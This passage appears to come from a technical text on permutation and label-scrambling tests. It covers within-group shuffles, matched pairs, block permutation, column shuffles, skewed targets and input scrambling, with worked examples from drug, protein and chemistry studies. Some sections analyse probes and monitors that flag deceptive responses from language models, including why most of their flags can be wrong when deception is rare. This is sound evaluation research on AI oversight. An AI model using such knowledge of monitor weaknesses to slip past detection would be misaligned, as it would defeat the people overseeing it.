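Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) showed in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* that the centre of the restricted null is a biased measure of how much a classifier has learned from the confound whenever the label also has a direct link with the features. Chaibub Neto had proposed the measure a year earlier. It seems natural after the two-topic example, where the null was centred at 0.80 and the probe read only topic.

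Suppose a different probe detects harm perfectly in the two-topic data and ignores topic. A within-topic shuffle labels 80 of the 100 A prompts harmful, and on average 64 of those 80 are truly harmful. Across both topics, the scrambled label matches the true one for 68% of prompts. The probe's AUROC against the scrambled labels therefore averages 0.68, even though it doesn't use topic. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) raises the same objection, that restricted scrambling leaves many examples with their true label.

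For a linear model with standardised variables, Chaibub Neto and colleagues give the average covariance between feature and label after a restricted shuffle as

θ_XA θ_AY + θ_XY θ_AY²

where θ_XA is the confound's effect on the feature, θ_AY its link with the label, and θ_XY the direct link between feature and label. Only the first term is the confound's contribution. For the perfect harm probe that term is zero, θ_AY is 0.6 and θ_XY is 1, which leaves 0.36. Half of 0.36 added to 0.5 gives the AUROC of 0.68.

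The p-value is still valid because the probe's real AUROC of 1 is far above 0.68. But the difference between the centre of the null and 0.5 shouldn't be interpreted as the amount of confounding.

### Swapping within matched pairs

The smallest possible groups are pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, matched as closely as possible in topic, length and wording. The analyst tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its labels. Each pair keeps one label of each kind either way, so detecting a feature that both prompts share does not help the probe predict the labels.

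Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 labellings, including the true one. If the true labelling scores best, the exact p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, which is the lowest possible with five pairs. With four pairs the minimum is 1/16, so the test cannot reach 0.05, and getting below 0.01 takes at least seven pairs. Running 999 random swaps on five pairs doesn't help, because about 31 of them will reproduce the true labelling and tie with it, and p will still be about 32/1000.

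The smallest possible p-value is 1/32 for a finished probe tested on five held-out pairs. If the analyst has only five pairs in total and refits the probe for each labelling, the minimum is usually 2/32, or 0.0625. One of the 32 labellings swaps all five pairs, reversing every harmful and harmless label. An ordinary logistic regression fitted to those labels is the original probe with its sign reversed, and it does exactly as well on the reversed test labels, so the true labelling always ties with the fully swapped one. With six pairs, the minimum is 2/64, or 1/32.

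The contrasting instructions in the Goldowsky-Dill training data already form pairs. Swapping within each pair would rule out the content of the factual sentence as an explanation, but not the wording of the instruction.

A valid scheme has to allow some labels to stay unchanged. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a control in which every test concept received a wrong parent category from the same relation. Accuracy fell from between 0.74 and 0.84, depending on the model, to below 0.02. Much of that fall was guaranteed, because a method that is right 84% of the time can be right at most 16% of the time once every answer in the key is wrong. The control shows that the scores depend on the answer key, but it doesn't give a null distribution, because a random shuffle would leave some answers correct. With two classes, changing every label would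 turn an AUROC of 0.97 into 0.03.

### Moving whole conversations

All these p-values depend on exchangeability, the condition that the permitted shuffles are equally likely under the null hypothesis. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues point out that this is weaker than independence. Prompts that all resemble each other to the same degree are exchangeable even though they aren't independent. Exchangeability can fail when some prompts resemble each other much more than they resemble the rest, as turns of one conversation or rewordings of one request do.

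Suppose a test set has 20 conversations, ten harmful and ten harmless, and each contains ten nearly identical prompts. Every prompt has its conversation's label, and a trained probe gives all ten prompts in a conversation almost the same score, so the 200 prompts provide only about 20 independent pieces of evidence. The probe's AUROC is 0.70.

| | Prompts shuffled one by one | Conversations shuffled whole |
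|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the null | 0.041 | 0.132 |
| Range of about 95% of scrambled AUROCs | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| p-value for an AUROC of 0.70 | below 0.001 | about 0.07 |

Shuffling labels prompt by prompt gives most conversations a mixture of labels, which never occurs in the real data. Chance matches and mismatches between labels and scores then largely cancel out within each conversation, making the null distribution about three times too narrow. If the probe's scores were unrelated to harm, the real AUROC would vary as much as an AUROC computed from 20 examples. An analyst who used the narrow null and rejected at 0.05 would then get a false positive about 30% of the time.

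The remedy is to shuffle labels between whole conversations, so that all ten prompts in a conversation change label together. A rejection then means that the link holds across conversations. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, tested this approach on simulated families, where relatives correspond to similar prompts. Free shuffling produced too many false positives when relatives resembled each other in both variables being compared. When they resembled each other in only one, the false positive rate stayed at the intended 5% in most simulations. For probes, this means that near-duplicate prompts inflate the false positive rate most when they also share a label, which they usually do.

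Shuffles that kept families together brought the error rate back to 5% but slightly reduced power. The 2015 study also used real scans of about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, four small brain regions appeared related to height, weight or body mass index. None remained significant when the shuffles kept families together.

Keeping conversations whole when shuffling labels can also expose a faulty split between training and test data. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) studied diagnostic classifiers trained on many recordings per person in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*. If the same person's recordings are in both the training and test sets, a classifier can recognise the person and repeat the diagnosis it saw in training. When they shuffled diagnoses person by person, a classifier that recognised people could learn the false diagnoses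 just as well, and the null distribution rose well above 0.5. When all of each person's recordings were in the same set, the null distribution was centred on 0.5.

This works only if the analyst shuffles the labels before splitting the data, so that both halves of a conversation get the same false label. Some analysts shuffle only the training labels and test against the true ones. If conversations are divided between the training and test sets, a probe that recognises them will predict their false training labels, which match the true test labels only by chance. The null score will then be near 0.5, so the real score will look impressive and the leak will go unnoticed.

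*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) used a variant for families of prompts with mixed labels. The study trained linear probes to tell whether a piece of evidence supports a causal claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or concerns a different question. The 144 training prompts came from 18 scenarios. In each of 1,000 scrambled runs, Kong and Li drew one random renaming of the labels for each scenario, applied it to all of that scenario's prompts and refitted the probe. Prompts in the same scenario that had shared a label therefore still shared one. Probes on all three models tested beat this null, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.66. Control tasks similarly keep labels consistent within a group, by giving every occurrence of a word the same random label.

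Block schemes are harder to apply when conversations differ in length. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues require blocks to be the same size if they are swapped whole. An analyst can swap only the conversations' labels instead, but moving a harmful label from a conversation of 30 prompts to one of three changes the number of harmful prompts. Shuffling among conversations of similar length mostly avoids this problem, as does reducing each conversation to a single score.

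The other drawback is that there may be few blocks. Ten conversations, half of them harmful, allow 252 different labellings, which is enough. Six allow only 20, so even for a finished probe the p-value can't go below 0.05, however many prompts the conversations contain. This limit is reasonable because six conversations are little evidence.

### Shuffling columns of activations

Shuffling each activation column separately is a different test from shuffling whole rows. Each activation keeps its own set of values, but the values in any one row now come from different examples. This breaks the correlations between activations as well as their link with the label. (Shuffling the words of a prompt or randomising the network's weights acts earlier, before the activations exist.)

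A column shuffle breaks the correlations between activations, so its null hypothesis is broader than a label shuffle's. Under it, the labels are unrelated to the activations and the activations are also unrelated to each other, which nobody believes. Breaking the correlations also raises the chance score of a search for the best single activation, as Rücker and colleagues found with random descriptors. A label shuffle is a simpler test of whether the label can be decoded.

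The more useful version shuffles each column within each class. Ojala and Garriga (2010) introduced it in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, alongside the ordinary label test, to find out whether a classifier exploits dependency between features. Harmful examples exchange values only with other harmful examples, so each activation on its own stays exactly as informative as before, and only the combinations of activations change.

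The test can detect that a classifier relies on a combination of activations. For example, one activation might be +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3, while a second activation is the same noise by itself. Alone, the first has an AUROC of 0.68 and the second doesn't help distinguish the classes, but subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise and separates the classes perfectly. After a within-class column shuffle, the noise in the two activations no longer matches, and a refitted probe can reach an AUROC of at most about 0.68. The AUROC on the real data is 1, far above that, so the test rejects.

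A good probe can fail this test, because it may rely on one very informative activation. Correlated activations can also make scrambled runs do better than the real one. Suppose ten activations all carry the signal from the previous example with identical noise. Averaging them doesn't reduce the noise, so the AUROC stays at 0.68. A within-class shuffle gives each activation different noise, so averaging removes most of it and the AUROC rises to about 0.93. The test as usually run then gives a p-value near 1, even though the activations depend on each other very strongly.

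Column shuffles also pose a problem for probes because they depend on the choice of axes. A linear probe can read any direction in activation space, and with the usual penalty on large weights, rotating the axes doesn't change its scores. In the noise-cancelling example, an analyst could describe the same two activations by their difference and their sum. The difference alone separates the classes perfectly, and shuffling within each class preserves that separation, so the test no longer rejects. Ojala and Garriga's test is informative when each column means something by itself, as a blood test result or a molecular descriptor does. Individual entries of the residual stream often don't, so the test's result may reflect the choice of axes as much as the probe.

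### What restricted scrambling can't fix

Restricted scrambling can hold fixed only recorded variables. If the two-topic dataset had a column for source but none for topic, and both sources contained the same mix of topics and labels, shuffling within sources would give a null near 0.50 and the topic-reading probe would pass. A pass therefore rules out only the listed confounds.

Controlling for more confounds leaves fewer labels that can be shuffled. Chaibub Neto handles several confounds at once by combining their categories, so that three age groups and two sexes make six groups. Ten topics, four length bands and three sources already make 120 groups. Spreading 200 prompts over 120 groups leaves many with a single prompt, whose label can't be swapped with another in its group.

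A group with only one label is just as unhelpful. If all 100 prompts on topic A are harmful and all 100 on topic B are harmless, a within-topic shuffle never changes the labels, so p is always 1 whether the probe detects topic or harm. That result isn't evidence against the probe, because the data can't separate the two explanations. The only solution is to collect harmless prompts on A and harmful ones on B. Adding one of each would make the test possible, with 101 × 101 = 10,201 labellings, but the result would then depend on how the probe scored those two prompts.

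Confounds such as length are harder to handle because they vary continuously, or nearly so, and few prompts share exactly the same value. The obvious approach is to sort prompts into length bands and shuffle the labels within each band. If the bands are wide, the longer prompts within a band may still be harmful more often, and a probe that reads length will do better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones. Chaibub Neto advises trying several ways of dividing up the variable.

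Narrower bands leave less of the confound behind, but they leave fewer prompts to shuffle within each band. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) examined this trade-off in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. Earlier theory had suggested using about n^(2/5) bands for n examples, which for 1,000 prompts means 16 bands of roughly 60. Chen and colleagues instead sorted the examples by the confound and paired neighbours, which gives 500 pairs. They showed that pairing reduces power by at most a constant factor if the data change smoothly with the confound. This is useful when the confound is length, because pairing neighbours is simple and the analyst doesn't have to choose the bands.

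The smoothness condition is essential because no test can handle every continuous confound, as Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). If a test keeps its false alarm rate at 5% for all continuous distributions in which labels and activations are unrelated given the confound, its chance of detecting a real relation is also no more than 5%. Roughly, a label could depend on the confound so jaggedly that prompts of almost equal length had quite different chances of being harmful, and no finite dataset would reveal it. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) describes two main ways to handle continuous confounds, which are to assume that the relation is smooth or that the distribution of either the labels or the activations given the confound is known.

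*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that shuffles one variable across the whole dataset, giving higher probability to shuffles that preserve its relation with the confound. The null hypothesis is that labels and activations are independent given the confound. Because this is symmetric, an analyst can shuffle the labels instead of the activations. If the labels mark harmful prompts and the confound is prompt length, this requires only a model of how likely a prompt of a given length is to be harmful, which is much easier to build than a model of thousands of activations.

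If q is that probability for a given prompt, each labelling with the right number of harmful labels gets a weight equal to the product of the odds, q/(1 − q), over the prompts labelled harmful. Suppose a long prompt has a q of 0.9, a short one has a q of 0.2, and exactly one must be labelled harmful. The odds are 9 and 0.25, so the long prompt gets the harmful label 97% of the time. A probe that reads only length will do about as well on the scrambled labels as on the true ones, so it will correctly fail the check.

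The test depends on an accurate model of q. If the model wrongly gives every prompt the same q, all labellings become equally likely, the test becomes a global shuffle again, and the length-reading probe passes. Berrett and colleagues bound the extra false alarms in terms of the model's distance from the true q. They also found that, in the worst case, shuffling is no more vulnerable to a bad model than the older conditional randomization test, which uses the same kind of model to draw new values instead of shuffling the existing ones.

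## When have skewed targets inflated a model's scores?

A model can score well without learning anything useful if the values it has to predict are lopsided. One label may dominate the dataset. If 90% of responses are honest, a model that always answers "honest" is right 90% of the time. Groups within the dataset may also have very different averages, so a model can do well just by recognising the group. Shuffling the labels across the whole dataset preserves a dominant label, so the scrambled runs show how high a score the imbalance alone can produce. But it also evens out the group averages, so the scrambled runs don't show how much the real model gained from telling the groups apart.

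### What guessing scores when 90% of responses are honest

Suppose a model labels each response "deceptive" with probability q, without looking at it. It is right about an honest response with probability 1 − q and about a deceptive one with probability q. If 90% of responses are honest, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q

Always answering "honest" (q = 0) gives an accuracy of 0.90, while guessing at the base rate (q = 0.1) gives 0.82. A probe with an accuracy of 0.88 would therefore do worse on these data than always answering "honest".

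| Way of guessing | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "honest" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Deceptive" 10% of the time | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "Deceptive" 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Always "deceptive" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 in every row because whatever a guesser gains on one class it loses on the other. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of deceptive responses caught). A guesser's F1 is low here, but it rises quickly when positive labels are common. With 60% positives, always answering "positive" gives an F1 of 0.75.

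Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5 however lopsided the labels are, but their PR-AUC depends on the share of positives. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. If 10% of responses are deceptive and the scores are random, about 10% of the responses above any threshold will be deceptive, so precision and PR-AUC will both be about 0.10. A PR-AUC of 0.60 would be no better than chance on a dataset with 60% positives, but far above chance on one with 1%.

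In small test sets, the chance level of PR-AUC is somewhat higher than the prevalence. If one of ten responses is deceptive, the usual estimate of PR-AUC is 1 divided by that response's rank. The average over the ten possible ranks is 0.29, although the prevalence is 0.10. An analyst who shuffles the labels gets the right chance level without having to know about this difference.

### Scrambled models with respectable scores

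Ouassaf and Alhatlani (2026), in *MERS-Mpro Predictor*, trained classifiers to recognise compounds that block an enzyme the MERS coronavirus needs. Of their 182 training compounds, 106 (58%) were active. They shuffled the activity labels 100 times and retrained their chosen model, a random forest, each time. The last column below is calculated from the 58%.

| Measure | Real model | Average after scrambling | Always answering "active" |
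|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.823 | 0.489 | 0.50 |
| PR-AUC | 0.884 | 0.644 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy | 0.717 | 0.500 | 0.58 |
| F1 | 0.772 | 0.596 | 0.74 |

A PR-AUC of 0.644 is about what random rankings should produce on this data. The reported sensitivities and specificities are consistent with a validation set of 22 active and 15 inactive compounds, for which a random ranking has an average PR-AUC of 0.63. Without the scrambled runs, a reader might mistake the 0.644 for moderate skill.

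The real model's PR-AUC is higher than its AUROC mostly because the scrambled average is also higher for PR-AUC. An AUROC of 0.823 is 65% of the way from the scrambled average to a perfect score, and a PR-AUC of 0.884 is 67% of the way. The same high baseline inflates the PR-AUC of the study's logistic regression, which was 0.707 on the validation set, compared with an AUROC of only 0.614.

The F1 row is a warning about relying on scrambled runs alone. The real model's 0.772 is far above the scrambled average, but only slightly above the 0.74 that anyone could get by calling every compound active. Scrambled models generally don't find that strategy. They give a mixture of answers, roughly in proportion to the labels they saw, and score close to a base-rate guesser. An analyst should therefore compare accuracy and F1 with the best constant answer as well as with the null distribution. (The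 study's own figures don't quite agree with each other. It reports a balanced accuracy of 0.664 for the random forest, but the sensitivity and specificity it gives average 0.641. Small differences between its scores don't deserve much weight.)

The imbalance ran the other way in *Machine learning prediction of intestinal α-glucosidase inhibitors* (Odugbemi, Nyirenda and colleagues, 2025), a search for diabetes drugs that slow the digestion of carbohydrates. Only 138 of the 626 compounds (22%) were active, so always answering "inactive" gives an accuracy of 0.78, and guessing at the base rate gives 0.66.

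They built twelve models, using two algorithms, with and without tuning, on three numerical descriptions of the molecules. Always answering "inactive" would have given an accuracy of 0.78 on the test set. After they shuffled the training labels and retrained, every model scored below that, with accuracy between 0.66 and 0.74 and balanced accuracy between 0.51 and 0.56. With the true labels, accuracy was 0.91 to 0.96 and balanced accuracy 0.82 to 0.92, so the models had learned something. But an accuracy of 0.91 is a much smaller improvement over a baseline of 0.78 than over one of 0.50.

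Odugbemi and colleagues report one scrambled result for each model, and a single shuffle can't give a p-value below 1/2. One of the scrambled AUROCs was 0.61. This was probably luck rather than a leak, because with about 28 active compounds in the test set, scrambled AUROCs should range from about 0.38 to 0.62. More shuffles would have settled the question with little extra compute.

### A common value can dominate a continuous target too

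When a probe predicts a number, such as how harmful a request is on a scale from 0 to 10, there is no majority label, but most requests may still score close to zero. A probe that is accurate on those requests and very inaccurate on the few dangerous ones will have a low average error.

Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, measured how much this matters in nine tasks that involve estimating a physical quantity from other sensors. They divided the range of the target into K bins of equal width, averaged the absolute error within each bin, and then averaged over the bins:

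balanced error = (1/K) Σₖ (average absolute error in bin k)

Suppose 95 readings fall in a low bin, where a model is off by 10 on average, and 5 readings fall in a high bin, where it is off by 400. The ordinary mean error is 29.5, but the balanced error, which weights the two bins equally, is 205.

In a real example, a neural network that estimated PM10, the concentration of small particles in the air, had an ordinary mean error of 54.7 and a balanced error of 242.1, 4.4 times as high. At the highest concentrations, when a city would need to issue health warnings, the network did about as badly as a model that always guessed the median. When the target was a battery's charge, whose values were spread more evenly, the balanced error was only 6% higher than the ordinary one.

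Puetz and colleagues also divide the model's balanced error by that of always guessing the median of the training data. A result below 1 means the model beats that guess. A scrambling test would give about the same denominator, because a model trained to minimise absolute error on shuffled targets can do no better than learn the median. Balanced errors are less stable than ordinary ones, since a handful of examples in a sparse bin count as much as thousands in a crowded one. Over ten training runs, the 95% margin on the average PM10 error was 1.7 for the ordinary measure and 16.9 for the balanced one.

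A constant answer can also score well when the target is a long list of numbers. In gene perturbation experiments, biologists alter one gene in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak et al., 2025) compared three machine learning models on genes whose alteration was not in their training data. It also tested a baseline that always predicted the average altered cell, whichever gene was altered. On the usual measure, the correlation between predicted and actual changes across all genes, the baseline beat all three models in all ten datasets.

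Many alterations to cells have the same general effects, such as triggering a stress response or stopping cell division, and this can inflate a model's scores. When Viñas Torné and colleagues measured changes from the average altered cell instead of from untreated cells, every method scored low. scGPT still did slightly better than the others, and its predictions could partly identify the alterations that damage chromosomes (AUROC 0.73), so it had probably learned some biology.

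A global shuffle would have exposed this problem. It reassigns the measured profiles among the altered genes but keeps each profile whole, so the average profile stays the same. A model retrained on the shuffled data can still learn that average and score almost as well as the baseline, which shows that a high score doesn't require learning which profile belongs to which gene.

### When group averages do most of the work

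Differences between groups are harder to spot. Suppose a probe predicts how harmful requests are, and the data are split evenly between two topics. Severity averages 8 on one topic and 4 on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. The overall average is 6, so each topic's average is 2 away from it and the variance between topics is 2² = 4. The variance within topics is 1, so the total variance is 5.

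A model that recognises only the topic will predict 8 or 4. Its errors have a variance of 1, and so

R² = 1 − (variance left over / total variance) = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8

The model's predictions correlate with the true severities at 0.89, but it cannot rank two requests on the same topic by severity. The topic-reading probe described earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.80, is the yes-or-no version of this case.

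Research on cancer drugs has had this problem on a large scale. Laboratories expose hundreds of cancer cell lines (tumour cells that grow indefinitely in a dish) to hundreds of drugs, and researchers train models to predict the concentration of a drug that a given cell line needs to be half killed. Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026), in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, tested a range of such models against a baseline that knows nothing about chemistry or biology:

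prediction = cell line's average + drug's average − overall average

The study used the largest public dataset, with 886 cell lines and 545 drugs. The baseline had an R² of 0.736 when the test combinations were chosen at random. The drug's average alone gave 0.675, and the cell line's average alone gave 0.060. Most of the variation comes from some drugs being much more potent than others. About half the models tested did not significantly beat the baseline.

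The most elaborate model, a deep neural network called DIPK, had a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual responses across all combinations of drug and cell line. When Bernett and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each drug, it dropped to 0.56. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a strong relation in pooled data is weak or absent within each group. The correlation within each cell line was still 0.89, because drugs tested on the same cell line differ in potency.

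The within-drug figure matters most to a doctor, who wants to know whether a drug will work better on this tumour than on others. To isolate it, Bernett and colleagues subtracted the baseline's predictions from both the true responses and the model's predictions, then recalculated R². On cell lines not used in training, DIPK explained 11% of the remaining variation and a random forest explained 19%. Drug averages explain about two-thirds of the total variation, so the random forest added about 6 percentage points.

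When whole drugs are held out, the baseline loses its main advantage because it has no average for a drug it hasn't seen. Even so, none of the other models significantly beat it, and their R² was near zero. They had also been depending on drug averages.

The comparison is limited because DrEval included only three previously published models, and its search for good settings was probably too coarse to get the best out of the deep networks. The coarse search could explain why the simpler random forest did better, but it seems less likely to explain why the same model's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.56.

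### Proteins that always interact

Models that predict whether two proteins bind, using only their amino acid sequences, typically had published accuracies of 95–99%. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) suspected that many of these models had learned which proteins have many known binding partners.

Biologists have recorded dozens of interaction partners for some proteins but only one or two for most. In two widely used datasets, PAN and HUANG, the non-interacting pairs were spread more evenly across proteins. As a result, most proteins appeared almost only in interacting pairs or almost only in non-interacting ones. A model could classify a new pair correctly by remembering which kind of pair its proteins had usually appeared in.

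Bernett and colleagues calculated how well a model could score this way, assuming it correctly classifies every test pair containing a protein with a one-sided record in the training data and guesses at random on the rest.

| Dataset | Interacting test pairs with such a protein | Non-interacting test pairs with such a protein | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUANG | 87% | 86% | 93% |
| PAN | 92% | 90% | 96% |
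| RICHOUX-STRICT | 40% | 51% | 73% |

For HUANG, the model is right about an average of 86.5% of pairs and half of the remaining 13.5%, for a total of 93.25%. Most methods had accuracies close to these figures on all three datasets, including the third, which its creators designed to limit the influence of popular proteins.

They then ran a scrambling test that left popularity intact. Degree-preserving rewiring replaces the real links in a network with random ones but keeps each protein's number of partners. In their version, which preserves the degrees on average, two proteins with degrees w₁ and w₂ are linked with probability

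w₁w₂ / (sum of all degrees)

In a network of 1,000 interactions, the proteins' partner counts add up to 2,000. After random rewiring, two proteins with 50 and 20 partners are linked half the time, while two proteins with two partners each are linked one time in 500. The rewired interactions are biologically meaningless, but proteins that had many partners still have many.

Bernett and colleagues rewired the interacting pairs in the training data, retrained six deep learning methods and several simpler ones, and tested them on real pairs. Most lost only a little accuracy, though they should have lost much more if they had been learning how proteins fit together. The deep learning methods still reached up to 97% accuracy and the simpler baselines up to 89%. Random forests generally lost more than the deep networks, and one network, D-SCRIPT, improved slightly on the HUANG dataset.

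High scores after rewiring show that popularity is enough to do well on these datasets, but the original models were trained on real interactions and could have used other information too. Another experiment makes it unlikely that they used much of it. The same study divided the proteins into two sets with dissimilar sequences, trained the methods on pairs from one set and tested them on pairs from the other. All the methods performed at or near chance. The training sets were about half as large, but that can hardly explain a fall from over 90% to about 50%.

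The choice of non-interacting pairs has also inflated scores in other networks. *Negative sampling strategies impact the prediction of scale-free biomolecular network interactions* reports that a random forest had an AUROC of 0.993 on a network of RNA–protein interactions when the negative examples were random pairs. The interaction probabilities it gave to true pairs had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the pairs' degree. The same model's AUROC was 0.548 when the negatives were chosen to balance the degrees.

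Later work suggests that sequences do contain some usable information about binding. In *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau*, Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025) used a dataset with equal numbers of interacting and non-interacting pairs. The training and test sets shared no proteins, and each protein appeared about equally often in both kinds of pair. Seven models of very different complexity, given inputs from the protein language model ESM-2, had accuracies between 57.5% and 64.5%. Several other groups had also plateaued at about 65% on the same data. These results are a real but modest improvement on the 50% expected by chance, and are far below 95%.

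### What a global shuffle would have found

An ordinary label-scrambling test would not have revealed any of the problems with drugs or proteins. Shuffling all the drug responses freely gives each drug a random sample of a few hundred responses from the whole dataset. The drug averages become nearly identical and account for less than 1% of the variation, down from 67.5%. A model that had only memorised drug averages would have an R² of about 0.68 on the real data and about 0 in every scrambled run, so it would get the lowest p-value the number of shuffles allows.

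The same problem arises in predicting protein interactions. Freely shuffling the "interacting" and "non-interacting" labels among the pairs gives each protein a mixture of both. Accuracy on the scrambled labels falls to about 50%, so a model can easily pass the check by learning only which proteins appear in many interacting pairs.

| | One label or value dominates | Groups have different averages |
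|---|---|---|
| What a free shuffle does to the skew | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Scrambled scores | As high as the imbalance makes them | Near the ordinary chance level |
| Can a model with no other skill pass? | No | Yes, easily |
| A better comparison | The best constant answer | Predicting each group's average |

Shuffling responses within each drug would preserve the drug averages, so the null distribution would account for them, as it did for topics when labels were shuffled within topics for the topic-reading probe. Preserving the cell line averages at the same time is harder, because each combination of drug and cell line has only one response, with nothing to swap with. Rewiring solves this for yes-or-no data such as protein interactions, because it keeps the totals on both sides. For continuous data, it is easier to subtract both averages first, as DrEval does, and score what remains.

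Scoring within groups can also reveal the problem, without any shuffling. DrEval, for example, computes a correlation for each drug. *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation*, by Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues, proposes a score for protein interactions that evaluates each protein separately, and performance drops on this score too.

Predicting group averages is sometimes legitimate. A laboratory that has tested a drug on most of its cell lines can use the drug's average response to fill in the gaps, and DrEval accepts testing on random combinations of drug and cell line for that purpose. A monitor might likewise be more accurate if it uses the fact that requests on a certain topic are usually harmful. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the model can distinguish cases within a group, or expects it to hold up when the groups change.

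### Why most of a good monitor's flags can be wrong

The dominant-label problem is extreme for monitors, because deception is presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in a test set. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 95% of deceptive responses with a 1% false positive rate, in line with the published results for the Goldowsky-Dill probe. Among 100,000 responses, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

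In general, if π is the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Share of responses that are deceptive | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The monitor and its AUROC are the same in every row. A developer who tests the monitor on equal numbers of deceptive and honest responses will find that 99% of its flags are right. Scrambling that test set's labels won't show that precision will be lower in deployment, because shuffling doesn't change the proportion of deceptive responses. The scrambled runs will have a precision of about 50%, whereas random flags in deployment would have a precision of 0.1%.

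Accuracy is even less useful here. When one response in 1,000 is deceptive, the monitor classifies about 99.0% of responses correctly, while assuming that every response is honest would be correct 99.9% of the time.

A monitor with 9% precision can still be useful. Flagged responses are 87 times as likely to be deceptive as responses in general, and a reviewer who reads 1,094 of them will find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to flagged responses. Sending them to a second, slower check does little harm, but blocking them automatically would block ten honest responses for every deceptive one. If a second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 90% of the responses flagged by both would be deceptive. Two probes that read the same activations would probably share many of their mistakes, so the real figure would be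 lower.

For half of the flags to be right at this prevalence, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.095%. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms, a developer would need to test it on about 3,150 independent honest responses to be 95% confident that the rate was below that.

Overall figures can also be misleading when groups differ. Suppose 90% of the honest responses come from casual chat, where the monitor's false positive rate is 0.2%, and 10% come from coding tasks, where it is 8.2%. The overall false positive rate is then 1%. Suppose also that, in each setting, one response in 1,000 is deceptive and the monitor catches 95% of the deceptive responses. About one flag in three is then correct in chat, compared with about one in 90 in coding.

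## What does scrambling the inputs or the network add?

An analyst can also keep the labels intact and scramble something else, such as the chemical descriptors, the text of the prompts or the language model's weights. If a score stays high after the scrambling removes the information a model supposedly uses, the model didn't need that information.

Shuffling the labels should bring a probe's score down to chance, but destroying one part of the input should only bring it down to the level that the remaining parts support. Suppose a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on a set of transcripts, and topic and length alone give 0.80. If the analyst cuts every lie out of the transcripts and retrains the probe, the score should fall to about 0.80. If it stays at 0.94, the score hardly depended on the lies.

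### Random numbers that predicted chemical yields

Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Reaction Performance in C–N Cross-Coupling Using Machine Learning*, trained models to predict the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. Their 3,955 reactions varied four components, including an additive that might spoil the reaction. The models used 120 computed descriptors of the molecules, and a random forest did best. According to the review *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction*, the random forest's typical error on a random 30% of the reactions was 7.8 percentage points of yield, with an R² of 0.92.

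In *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, Chuang and Keiser (2018) replaced the descriptors with random numbers. With random descriptors, the error was 7.9 points and the R² was 0.91. They concluded that the experiment couldn't distinguish a model trained on chemistry from one trained on noise.

The random numbers worked because each molecule kept the same ones in every reaction, so they identified the molecule. There were 22 additives, each used in about 180 reactions, and a random split puts about 126 of each additive's reactions in the training data. If an additive's first number is 0.31 and its yields are usually low, the forest can learn that 0.31 means a low yield. It can then predict low yields for that additive's other 54 reactions without any chemical information.

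A random descriptor only identifies a molecule, so it is useless for one that wasn't in the training data, whereas a chemical descriptor might show that the new molecule resembles a familiar one. The original team's *Response to Comment* (Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, 2018) relied on this difference, reporting that the chemical descriptors significantly outperformed the random ones in out-of-sample predictions.

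The same laboratory later ran a stricter version of the comparison and credited the exchange with Chuang and Keiser for the change of method. In *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021) held out every reaction involving one additive, trained on the rest, and repeated this for all 22 additives. The chemical descriptors improved on random ones by 2–6%, which the team said would not make the model more useful for prediction. On another dataset, of 740 reactions involving 37 alcohols, the team compared nine methods, including one with random descriptors and one that averaged past yields, and found none detectably better than the others.

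Chuang and Keiser were therefore right about the original test, but the descriptors did contain some transferable information, as the original team had claimed, though not much. The small advantage was still scientifically useful. When Żurański and colleagues replaced the descriptors of one component at a time with random numbers, only replacing the additive's descriptors made a significant difference. The most important additive descriptors described a particular carbon atom, which suggested how some additives might react with the palladium and poison the catalyst. Laboratory experiments supported this explanation.

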